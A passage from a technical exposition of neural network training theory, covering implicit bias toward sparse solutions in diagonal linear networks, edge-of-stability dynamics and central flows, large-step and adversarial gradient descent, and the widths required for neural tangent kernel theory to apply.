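The formula for the coefficients implies that the network stays close to linear while they are small compared with α^D. Reducing the exponential loss to ε requires coefficients of about log(1/ε), so the change from one regime to the other should come when log(1/ε) is comparable to α^D. Moroshko and colleagues proved that it does. If log(1/ε) grows more slowly than α^D, training ends at the kernel solution. If the ratio μ = α^D/log(1/ε) converges to a positive number, training ends at the classifier that minimises Woodworth's penalty, with μ in place of α^D, subject to a fixed margin. If μ goes to zero, training ends at the ℓ1 solution.

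The results for a positive or vanishing μ require a condition on the support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary. Throughout the late part of training, any example that does not end up as a support vector must stay further from the boundary than the nearest examples, by at least a fixed factor. On one dataset, the condition failed once μ dropped below about 0.04, and the classifier then left the predicted path. At depth 3 and above, the condition often fails near the end of training, because the true infinite-time limit involves a different measure of size, which favours sparsity even more than the ℓ1 norm.

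### Losses too small for a computer to store

To see how far training must go, Moroshko and colleagues simulated depth-2 networks on datasets of just three points in three dimensions. On a dataset that met the condition, the classifier visibly left the kernel solution at about μ = 0.5 and came close to the sparse one at μ = 0.001. These values translate into losses through ε = exp(−α²/μ):

| Initial scale α | Loss at μ = 0.5 (leaving the kernel regime) | Loss at μ = 0.001 (close to the sparse limit) |
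|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ | about 10⁻⁴ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ |

The smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. A standard program would therefore round the loss to zero well before a network with α = 1 got close to its limit, unless it stored the logarithm of the loss. Plain gradient descent would also take far too long, so the simulations divided each gradient by the loss.

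At the reference budget, the 1/t rate from the linear case gives a loss of about 10⁻⁶, so log(1/ε) is 13.8. With α = 1, μ is 0.07. The network has left the kernel regime but is well short of the sparse limit, so neither limit theorem describes it. Reaching μ = 0.001 would require either shrinking the initial weights by a factor of eight (α ≈ 0.12) at the same loss or keeping α = 1 and lowering the loss to 10⁻⁴³⁴.

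This conversion assumes that the boundary formula, proved for large α, also holds for small α. In the simulations, the log(1/ε) needed to get within 5% of the sparse solution stayed proportional to α^D at small α too, which supports the assumption.

Depth also helps here. To get within a tolerance δ of the ℓ1 solution, log(1/ε) must be about α^D times e^(1/δ) at depth 2, but only α^D times a power of 1/δ at greater depth. On a dataset where networks of depth 2, 3 and 10 have the same sparse limit, the deeper networks approached it at larger losses. Even so, Moroshko and colleagues concluded that reasonable initialization scales and losses leave training between the two regimes.

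### Smaller weights take longer to start growing

Making α very small slows training at first, because the weights start close to a saddle point. When all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero too, and the network is at a flat spot that is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

Take a single coefficient w^D with input 1, target 1 and half the squared error as the loss. While w is small, it grows at the rate dw/dt = D·w^(D−1). At depth 2 this is exponential growth, and w reaches a normal size after a time of about ½ log(1/α). At greater depth the time is about

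$$\frac{1}{D(D-2)\,\alpha^{D-2}}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the number of steps is roughly:

| Initial scale α | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 3,300 | 125,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 580 | 3.3 million | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶⁰ | 7,000 | 3 × 10⁶¹ | 10¹²¹ |

At depth 2, starting very close to the saddle adds little training time. The reference budget is too small for any α below about 0.00003 at depth 3, or below 0.0035 at depth 4. For a fixed small α, the escape time grows exponentially with depth, which matches a result of Shamir (2019) that Moroshko and colleagues cite.

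So depth helps less than the values of α suggest. In the example with nearly tied inputs, depth 2 needs α ≈ 10⁻¹¹ and depth 3 needs only 0.024, but both take around 1,100 steps to escape at a learning rate of 0.01. As a compromise, Woodworth and colleagues recommend the largest α at which the model still generalises well.

### Learning one component at a time

Near the saddle, the predictions are close to zero, so the prediction error barely changes and each coefficient grows at its own steady rate. With a tiny α, one coefficient reaches a normal size while the rest are still negligible. The network quickly fits the data as well as it can with that coefficient, then the loss levels off at a new saddle and the process repeats. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out which saddles a depth-2 network visits and when it jumps between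 them.

The rule can be worked through by hand. Each inactive coefficient accumulates the correlation between its input and the current error, and becomes active when the total reaches ±½ log(1/α). The active coefficients then minimise the loss without changing sign, while the inactive ones keep their totals.

In one example, a network trains on two inputs, (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7), with targets 1 and 0. The first coefficient becomes active at time 1 and settles at 0.8, which cuts the summed squared error from 1 to 0.2. At time 4 the third coefficient becomes active and rises to 1.4, while the first falls back to zero and the error drops to 0.02. At time 5.6 the fourth becomes active, and the network fits both targets with the third coefficient at 1.43 and the fourth at −0.20.

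Stopping this run between times 1 and 4 would give a sparse model that depends only on the first input, which the final solution doesn't use. A model can therefore be sparse long before it becomes the sparse model that the theorem describes.

The two training examples come from *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the rule to deeper networks and to a broader class of depth-2 networks. In these networks, different coefficients can become active at different totals, depending on the architecture and the relative sizes of the starting weights. The endpoint then minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, which may select different inputs than the unweighted norm would. In the example, halving the penalty on the first coefficient changes the solution to 1.0 on the first input and −0.71 on the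 fourth.

They tested the theory on a depth-2 network of this broader class, using an initial scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, a learning rate of 0.1 and high-precision arithmetic. The coefficients paused close to the predicted values. One of them changed sign between passes 3,000 and 4,000 over the data, so the later stages were still reachable at this scale, as expected if the escape time at depth 2 grows only logarithmically as the scale shrinks. For three layers, Zhao and colleagues derive an escape time inversely proportional to the scale, which would make the same experiment impossible.

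They treat the limit as a tool for analysis and say that infinitesimal initialisation is impractical in real applications, where weights start with a finite variance. They also leave open whether the results carry over to Adam. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's theorems cover finite initial weights and finite steps, but they leave Adam and non-linear networks to future work.

### What carries over to other networks

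In a fully connected linear network, the natural counterpart of a sparse solution is a low-rank weight matrix. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied initial weights whose variance is the width to the power −γ. As the width grows, training starts near a global minimum if γ is below 1 and near a saddle if γ is above 1. For very large γ, they conjectured that training passes a series of saddles of increasing rank, and they proved a result about the path between the first two. Standard initialisation schemes make the variance proportional to one over the width, which is the borderline case γ = 1.

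ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, are harder to analyse, and the start of training is the best-understood stage. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and a small but finite initial scale λ. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and the force on each unit depends only on the data and on which examples activate it. The units' weight vectors change direction much faster than they grow. After a time proportional to log(1/λ), nearly all the units that are still active point in one of a few directions, and their weights are still small. Most of the datasets that theorists have fully analysed have only one or two such directions.

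Alignment makes the network simpler, because many units end up doing the same job, but it can also prevent the network from fitting its data. For ReLU networks, a small initial scale can therefore prevent fitting as well as slow training. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which the units lose the variety of directions they need, and training from a small enough scale gets stuck at a stationary point with a positive loss, even with infinite width and infinite training time.

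The theorem about alignment assumes that the function guiding the units' directions has no saddle points, and it doesn't determine where training ends on a general dataset, so there are only experiments to go on. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after multiplying a standard initialisation by different values of α. Each network fitted all its training images and reached a loss below 10⁻⁵. The error on new images was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave an error of 2.7%, so the networks with large α gained little from being able to change their features.

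These results roughly agree with Moroshko's boundary, although the scale of α is not strictly comparable. A loss of 10⁻⁵ makes log(1/ε) about 11.5, which is more than α² = 4 and far less than α² = 2,500. A deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. For both networks, the standard initialisation, α = 1, gave good test error and lay just outside the kernel regime. Greater width can also move a network into the kernel regime, and weight decay can move it back out late in training, so the initial scale alone doesn't determine which regime a practical network is in.

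## Does training in finite steps follow the gradient-flow path?

Woodworth's rule for which solution a diagonal linear network converges to, like many of the other results on sparse solutions, is a theorem about gradient flow, but real optimisers take finite steps. How much this matters depends on how strongly the loss curves, because a step that is too long for the curvature overshoots.

### The stability threshold

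Suppose the loss is ½ax² for a single weight x. The slope is ax, and a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If a = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten steps. A learning rate of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, and x grows to about six times its size in ten steps. In general, x shrinks only if the curvature is below 2/η. The toy model with inputs (1, 2) has a curvature of 5, which is why its error stopped shrinking at a learning rate of 0.4.

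Gradient flow has no such threshold. In this example x decays as e^(−20t), and a larger curvature only makes it decay faster.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. If a second weight has curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.11 shrinks its error by 11% per step, while the first weight's error grows with each step. The sharpness is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the sharpness is above 2/η, even if the error shrinks in other directions.

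### Networks train at the threshold

The sharpness of a quadratic loss is constant, but in a neural network it changes as the weights move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured it during full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 1/300, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below the threshold of 600. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

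The loss then resumed falling, with many small rises along the way, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, although a quadratic model predicts that such a run will diverge. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They saw it in fully connected and convolutional networks, in a Transformer trained on text, and with both squared error and cross-entropy. The learning rate in effect caps the sharpness. When they cut the rate from 1/100 to 1/150 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started climbing again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

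While the sharpness was below the threshold, gradient descent stayed close to the gradient-flow path in many of the networks, including three standard image classifiers, but not in the Transformer. For one of those classifiers, a VGG network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the numerically computed gradient-flow path. To stay on that path, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training finished in 329 steps. The threshold at that rate is 12.5, so the faster run presumably passed through much flatter regions than the gradient-flow path does.

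The reference budget easily covers 16,622 steps, so following gradient flow is feasible for this network. But few developers would accept training that is fifty times slower.

The precise threshold applies only to full-batch training. With mini-batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although Cohen and colleagues note that larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. With cross-entropy, the sharpness tends to fall at the end of training, because the loss is nearly flat once the margins are large. A classifier may therefore have left the edge of stability by the time it slowly turns towards the maximum-margin direction.

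### A continuous path that includes the swings

Training can continue at the threshold without diverging because the swings reduce the sharpness. The loss ½yx² − 0.02y, with weights x and y, shows how. Near x = 0 its sharpness is y, and the second term makes the loss fall as y rises. Under gradient flow, x shrinks to zero and y grows forever. But if gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 starts at x = 0.2 and y = 20, exactly at the threshold, x flips between 0.2 and −0.2 at every step. The slope along y is ½x² − 0.02, which is zero at both points, so y stays at 20. Larger swings would push y down, and smaller ones would let it rise.

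The same feedback operates in networks. If the weights are displaced by x from their average position along the sharpest direction u, the gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

where S is the sharpness. Over many swings x averages to zero, so the middle term cancels. But x² is never negative, so the last term keeps pushing the weights towards lower sharpness.

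Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this expansion to replace gradient flow with a different continuous path, the central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² is the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further, which is 0.04 in the two-weight example. When several directions reach the threshold together, a small optimisation problem determines the swings in all of them.

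The central flow amounts to gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Raising the learning rate η speeds up movement through that region but also shrinks it, so it can change the path training takes.

In one test, a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 reached the threshold in one direction at about step 2,900 and in a second at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings along each direction and the smoothed loss curve, both here and for several other architectures. An earlier correction to gradient flow, which penalises large gradients, helped a little below the threshold but failed at the threshold itself.

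The loss never rises along the central flow. The measured loss is higher because the weights oscillate across a valley in the loss while their average stays near the bottom. In the two-weight example, this oscillation adds 0.4 to the loss. Averaging recent weights or lowering the learning rate removes much of this excess, so the raw loss curve can understate how far training has progressed.

The central flow is not yet a theory of language-model training. Its derivation is informal, and errors build up when the loss spikes, which happens more often with cross-entropy. Cohen and colleagues found that the flow also becomes less accurate at larger learning rates. They extended the method to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, but only for full-batch training. Language-model pre-training uses cross-entropy, mini-batches and AdamW.

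### Large and noisy steps can change the solution

In linear regression, the step size affects only the path. At a learning rate of 0.3, the toy model overshoots at every step, but it still ends at (1, 2) because every update is a multiple of the input.

A diagonal linear network loses this property. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied the two-layer case with squared loss. They proved that if training with finite steps fits the data, it minimises nearly the same penalty as gradient flow, but with a different initial scale for each input i:

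$$\alpha_{\text{eff},i}^2 = \alpha^2 \exp\Big(-\sum_k q(\eta\, g_{k,i})\Big), \qquad q(s) = -\ln|1-s^2| \approx s^2$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to coefficient i at step k. For moderate steps, the effective scale is smaller than α. Smaller initial weights favour sparse solutions, so larger steps may help, but this does not guarantee that they will.

Shrinking the effective scales helps only if they all shrink by similar amounts. When the scales are small, the penalty on a coefficient is roughly its absolute value times ln(1/α_eff), where α_eff is the effective scale for that input. At a scale of 0.1, this factor is 2.3. If training reduces one input's scale to 0.001 while the others stay at 0.1, the factor for that input triples to 6.9, and the network becomes less likely to use it.

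In full-batch gradient descent, the gradients are largest for the inputs the sparse solution uses, so large steps penalise those inputs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here uses one randomly chosen example per step, spreads noise almost evenly over all the inputs. Even and colleagues tested both methods on 20 examples with 30 inputs, of which 3 mattered. Larger steps improved the SGD solution on new data and worsened the full-batch one, most strongly just below the learning rate at which training diverges. Near that rate, the sparse solution was too sharp for full-batch gradient descent to settle at, and the useful coefficients swung back and forth while drifting towards zero.

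An earlier analysis had isolated the effect of noise. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled SGD as gradient flow with added random motion. In this model the effective scale is

$$\alpha_{\text{eff},i} = \alpha \exp\Big(-2\eta\, m_i \int_0^\infty L\,dt\Big)$$

where m_i is the mean square of input i. The integral is the area under the loss curve, so slower training has a stronger effect. If η = 0.01, m_i = 1 and the area is 50, the effective scale is 37% of the actual one. SGD therefore needs less extreme initial weights than gradient flow to reach the same sparsity. In simulations with 40 examples and 100 inputs, of which 5 mattered, it found better solutions than gradient descent over a range of initial scales.

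For small steps, the gradient-flow result holds up to a bounded error. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved that, at any depth, finite steps change the effective initialisation by an amount at most proportional to the largest step. An earlier proof for deep networks required exponentially small steps.

### In logistic regression, a rising loss can speed up training

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) analyzes gradient descent with any constant learning rate η for a linear classifier on separable data. If η is large, the loss goes up and down at first. This phase lasts at most on the order of η steps, or n steps if the number of examples n is larger. Once the loss drops below 1/η, it never rises again, and after t more steps it is at most about 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithms and the margin.

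A larger learning rate prolongs the unstable phase but speeds up the stable one. For T steps and a margin of γ, Wu and colleagues set the learning rate to η = γ²T/120, which limits the unstable phase to half the steps. The final loss is then at most on the order of 1/T², again ignoring logarithms. They also constructed a dataset on which any constant-step run whose loss never rises has a loss of at least a constant times 1/T, so the faster rate requires the early rises.

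Their formulas include all the constants, so they can be evaluated at the reference budget for inputs of length at most one:

| Margin γ | Loss bound with η = 1 | Balanced η | Loss bound with balanced η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | about 2,080 | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | about 83 | 0.0016 |

The guaranteed gain is a factor of about 130 for the larger margin, but only about 5 for the smaller one. With a margin of 0.1, the bound also requires a dataset of at most 83 examples, although Wu and colleagues suspect this restriction is unnecessary.

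For any fixed learning rate, the weights still eventually turn towards the maximum-margin direction. The proof of this fails when the learning rate grows with the budget, and Wu and colleagues leave that case open. Even if the usual 1/log(ηt) rate held, raising η from 1 to 2,080 would reduce the angular error at a million steps only from 0.072 to 0.047 radians.

### Adversarial training with large steps

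Developers use adversarial training to make models more robust to inputs altered to cause errors. Before each update, an attack alters every training input within a fixed limit to raise the loss, and the model trains on the altered inputs. If the attack can change each number in the input by up to c, the worst change reduces a linear classifier's score w·z by c times the ℓ1 norm of w. The target is then the robust maximum-margin direction, which has the largest margin after the worst allowed change.

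Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent converges to this direction at any constant learning rate, provided some linear classifier can withstand the attack on all the training data. After t steps, the angular error is at most a constant times ln ln t/ln t. In 2020, Li and colleagues had proved a bound of order 1/√(ln t), but for a learning rate exponentially small in the square root of the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which gives a learning rate of about 10⁻²⁴ with the constants set to one. A million steps of that size would barely move the weights, so the 2020 theorem did not describe any practical training run.

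With constants of one, the rates compare as follows:

| Steps t | Earlier adversarial rate, 1/√(ln t) | New adversarial rate, ln ln t/ln t | Ordinary training, 1/ln t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 10⁶ (reference budget) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 10¹² | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Feng and Paudice also showed that the new rate cannot be improved in general. Their example has two inputs with the same label, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and an attack of size c = 0.25. Ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1). Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate because the attack can cancel it in the first input. This convergence is slow because the weight on the second coordinate keeps growing, like 4 ln ln t, while the weight on the first grows like 4 ln t. With a learning rate of 1, the classifier is still about 12° from the robust direction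 after a million steps, and getting within 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) would take about 10²⁸¹ steps.

For any one dataset, the adversarial loss falls roughly as 1/t, but no rate holds for all datasets. For any budget of T steps, with T above 64/c, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant at every constant learning rate. The dataset has a single example, with one large coordinate and very many tiny ones that the attack can reverse. Large steps make the weights on the tiny coordinates jump back and forth across zero, and small steps leave the weight on the large coordinate too small. If training continues past T, the loss goes to zero but rises infinitely often along the way. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss would eventually stop rising, and large steps would speed up training.

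This construction is too extreme to predict what happens on real data. It needs 16T⁴ + 1 coordinates, which is at least 286 million for c = 1. The loss it guarantees is also small, about 0.005 compared with 0.69 at the start. But it does rule out a general guarantee that adversarial training will reach a low loss within a fixed number of steps regardless of the number of inputs.

Adversarial training also changes how sharpness behaves. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. In ordinary training, the sharpness nearly always rose to about 2/η and hovered there. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and drifted down to well below that threshold. Random changes to the inputs did not have this effect, so the drop seems to come from the attack. For a model with two weights, they proved that the final sharpness is close to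 2/η without an attack and on the order of η + c² with one. If η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the sharpness is about 200 without an attack and on the order of 0.02 with one. They have no general explanation for the decline. They also held the altered inputs fixed when measuring the networks' sharpness, so the measurements leave out how the attack changes with the weights. Lower sharpness does not show that a network is robust on new inputs, and this robustness can get worse during long adversarial training (robust overfitting).

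### Which conclusions survive finite steps

In linear models, finite steps lead to the same endpoint as gradient flow. Linear regression reaches the same solution at any learning rate for which it converges, and both kinds of logistic regression still converge to their maximum-margin directions at any fixed learning rate. In either kind, the loss is not guaranteed to fall at every step. The weights also still turn toward those directions logarithmically slowly, so a safety argument that needs the exact robust direction fails at a million steps, whether the steps are large or small.

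In networks with two or more layers, gradient flow can predict the wrong solution as well as the wrong path. For a full-batch run, a developer can check whether gradient flow is a reasonable approximation by multiplying the sharpness by the learning rate throughout training. If the product stays well below 2, gradient flow often approximates the run well, though it failed for one of the Transformers. If the product settles near 2, a proof about gradient flow doesn't apply to the run, and the central flow is the better approximation. Mini-batch training with AdamW has no equally simple test, so developers have to compare claims based on gradient flow with real runs.

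## How wide must a network be for infinite-width theory to describe it?

Infinite width is the most useful limit for theorists because it turns training a non-linear network into solving a linear equation with a known solution. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved this result in 2018, when they introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Language model layers are usually a few thousand units wide, so the theorem's value depends on how quickly networks approach the limit as they get wider.

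### The equation for the training error

Let f(x; w) be the network's output for input x and weights w. Close to the starting weights w₀, the network is approximately equal to its linearisation:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can be a complicated function of the input x. Training it amounts to linear regression with the gradients ∇f(x; w₀) as the features.

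Now let r_i be the error on training example i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow each example pushes the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its error. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i; w)\cdot\nabla f(x_j; w)$$

K is the NTK, and its entry K_ij measures how much correcting example j changes the output on example i. In the toy model with inputs (1, 2), K is the single number 1² + 2² = 5, so the error decayed as e^(−5t).

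The equation is exact at any width but hard to use, because K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training (*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If K were constant, the errors would decay exponentially at rates given by its eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalue would set the slowest rate.

### Why the kernel stops changing

A small network that can be solved exactly shows what width does. It has p hidden units and the output

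$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j w_j x$$

The network trains on one example with input 1 and target 1. Half of the p units start at a = w = 1 and the other half at a = 1, w = −1, so the output starts at zero. The kernel is the average of a² + w² over the units, and it starts at 2. Solving the gradient-flow equations shows that the kernel grows to 2√(1 + 1/p) by the time the network fits the example.

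| Width p | Growth of the kernel during training | Final value of a weight that started at 1 and grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1.005 |

Each unit reaches the output through a factor of 1/√p, so its gradient is small and its weights move only about 1/√p. Together, the p units still change the output by 1, but the kernel changes only slightly because it is an average over units that each change slightly. Its change shrinks as 1/p here because the two halves of the network nearly cancel. In general it shrinks as 1/√p. If the starting weights are random, the kernel averages p independent terms, so it approaches a fixed value as p grows, with an error of about 1/√p.

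The theorem takes width to infinity before training time, so the order of limits matters again. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) also lists an infinitesimal learning rate as an assumption. Networks that train at the edge of stability violate this assumption at any width.

### The scaling of the output, rather than width alone

If the same network uses 1/p instead of 1/√p, the growing weights have to reach 1.55 to fit the example, and the kernel grows by 41%. These figures are the same at every width, so widening the network does not bring it closer to the kernel regime.

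Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this holds generally. For the squared loss, a model behaves like its linearisation if

$$\|h(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

where h is the vector of outputs, y the targets, Dh the gradients and D²h the rate at which the gradients change. The first factor is the distance the outputs have to travel, and the second measures how much the gradients change along the way. In the small network the product is 1/(2√p) with the first scaling and 1/2 with the second.

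If a model's output starts at zero, multiplying the output by a constant c divides this quantity by c. A large enough c can therefore push nearly any smooth model into the kernel regime, however narrow the model is. In a D-layer network without biases, multiplying the starting weights by α multiplies the output by α^D, which explains why α^D marked the boundary between the regimes in diagonal networks.

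Longer training makes the approximation harder to guarantee. Chizat and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between the network and its linearisation that grows as k²/c after k steps. At the reference budget of 10⁶ steps, k² is 10¹², so c would have to be enormous for this bound to guarantee a small gap. Another of their bounds doesn't grow with training time, but it holds only if c is large compared with a quantity that depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

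They also checked whether the kernel regime is a good place to be. They trained two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with seven or eight times the usual number of channels, once normally and once with the output multiplied by 10⁷:

| Network | Normal training, test accuracy | Kernel regime, test accuracy | Kernel regime, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
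| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

A linear method with random, untrained features had reached 84.2% on the same task. The linearised networks had more than enough weights to fit their training images, but some eigenvalues of their kernels were so small that the errors barely decayed in the time available. Their accuracies therefore partly reflect limited training time. A linearised network with a specially designed architecture has reached 77.4%. Chizat and colleagues accepted that very wide networks with standard initialisation become lazy, but concluded that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

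### The widths that the theorem requires

Most convergence proofs give the required width only as "polynomial" in the number of examples. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the whole argument for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and so had to state all the constants. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of p tanh units, a 1/√p output scaling, fixed biases and an output that starts at zero. If p is large enough, with high probability gradient flow shrinks the squared training error at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs.

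The width has to meet two conditions. The kernel must be close to its infinite-width value at the start, and it must stay close while the weights move. Zhu evaluated both for random inputs and a success probability of 99%:

| Condition | 16 training inputs | 32 training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel accurate at the start | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ units | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ units |
| Kernel accurate throughout training | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ units |

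Each input in the smaller problem had 8 numbers, so even at the lowest width figure for the full theorem, the network would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ trainable weights to fit 16 numbers. That is more than a million times as many weights as Instella-MoE has.

With Zhu's constants, the second condition works out at roughly

$$p > 450{,}000\,\frac{n^4}{\lambda_0^4}$$

for n training inputs. With 16 inputs, n⁴ is 65,536 and λ₀ is about 0.059, which makes 1/λ₀⁴ about 84,000. All three factors are large, and the last two get worse on realistic problems. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula would give about 10²⁹ units even if λ₀ stayed the same, and more data usually make it smaller.

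The first condition is much easier to improve. Zhu noticed that the standard argument overestimates how much the units' contributions to the kernel vary. A tighter estimate lowers the width needed for an accurate starting kernel to between 550,000 and 1.4 million units for 16 inputs, and between 590,000 and 1.9 million for 32. If the kernel may be off by 0.3, about 9,000 units are enough for 16 inputs. But 0.3 is several times λ₀, so a kernel with that error could have a zero eigenvalue and never fit part of the data. Lean checked the inequality behind these smaller widths, but the widths are numerical estimates.

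The width this proof requires is sufficient but may not be necessary. The proof bounds the kernel's drift by assuming that the units' movements add up in the worst possible way, but in real networks they may partly cancel, as they do in the small network above. According to *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023), Bowman and Montúfar (2022) needed a width of only about the number of training examples for a result that applies up to a stopping time. The required widths therefore can't settle whether a practical network is in the kernel regime, so someone has to measure the network to find out.

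### Three tests on real networks

Wenger and colleagues tested predictions about optimisation, uncertainty and forgetting, three areas where researchers had used the kernel regime to justify an algorithm or explain an observation.

The optimisation test concerned natural gradient descent, a method that uses curvature to take better steps. A 2019 theorem guarantees that it converges quickly if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start and the gradients are stable. Stability means that the gradients change by no more than a set amount when the weights move anywhere within a certain distance. Wenger and colleagues expressed the stability condition as a number that must not exceed 1/2.

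The first test used a case the theorem was meant to cover, a two-layer ReLU network trained on 16 synthetic points. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the stability number was still above 1/2 at a width of 10⁷, the largest tested. In theory, the change in the gradients shrinks as the width to the power −1/6, so halving it requires a network 64 times as wide. Networks with three and five layers failed the same condition. For a ten-layer WideResNet, an image classifier, trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the stability number was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding data increased it further.

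These measurements show that the guarantee doesn't apply to the networks tested, but they don't show that natural gradient descent is slow on them. Like Zhu's widths, the stability condition is sufficient for fast convergence. It also covers every direction the weights could move in, including many they would never take in training.

The test of uncertainty estimates measured performance directly, on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward for that action. A common strategy is to pick the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and γ times the uncertainty, so γ sets how much the algorithm explores. NTK theory gives a formula for γ with a near-optimal guarantee. On six standard datasets, networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and γ set by the formula did worse than every alternative except choosing at random, and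 often no better than random. Raising the width to 1,024 made no visible difference. The formula's γ quickly becomes so large that the algorithm explores almost all the time. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, and the experiments in the paper that proposed the formula had also used a constant.

Forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new tasks. In the kernel regime the weights hardly move, so wider networks should forget less. Earlier experiments had seemed to confirm this prediction. Wenger and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a two-layer network trained on nine rotated versions of MNIST in sequence. As the width grew, forgetting fell steadily and the relative movement of the weights approached zero.

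When the WideResNets trained for 5 passes over each task, wider networks forgot less, mostly because they had learned each task less well and had less to forget. After 50 passes they had learned the tasks properly, and width no longer reduced forgetting. The weights also kept moving a long way at every width tested. An experiment that stops training early can therefore make a network seem to be in the kernel regime when it isn't.

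Wenger and colleagues limited their conclusion to networks with NTK scaling and widths in current use. Three years later, Zhu still described the full theorem's widths as far beyond those of any network trained in practice. Of the three results, the bandit result is the most damaging for practical use, because there the theory gave a specific number that was bad.

### An infinite-width limit that keeps feature learning

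The kernel regime is only one possible infinite-width limit. In 2021 Yang and Hu derived another, the maximal update parametrisation (muP), by finding the largest updates that keep a network stable as it gets wider. Under muP the network's features change by the same amount per step at any width, so an infinitely wide network is still in the rich regime.

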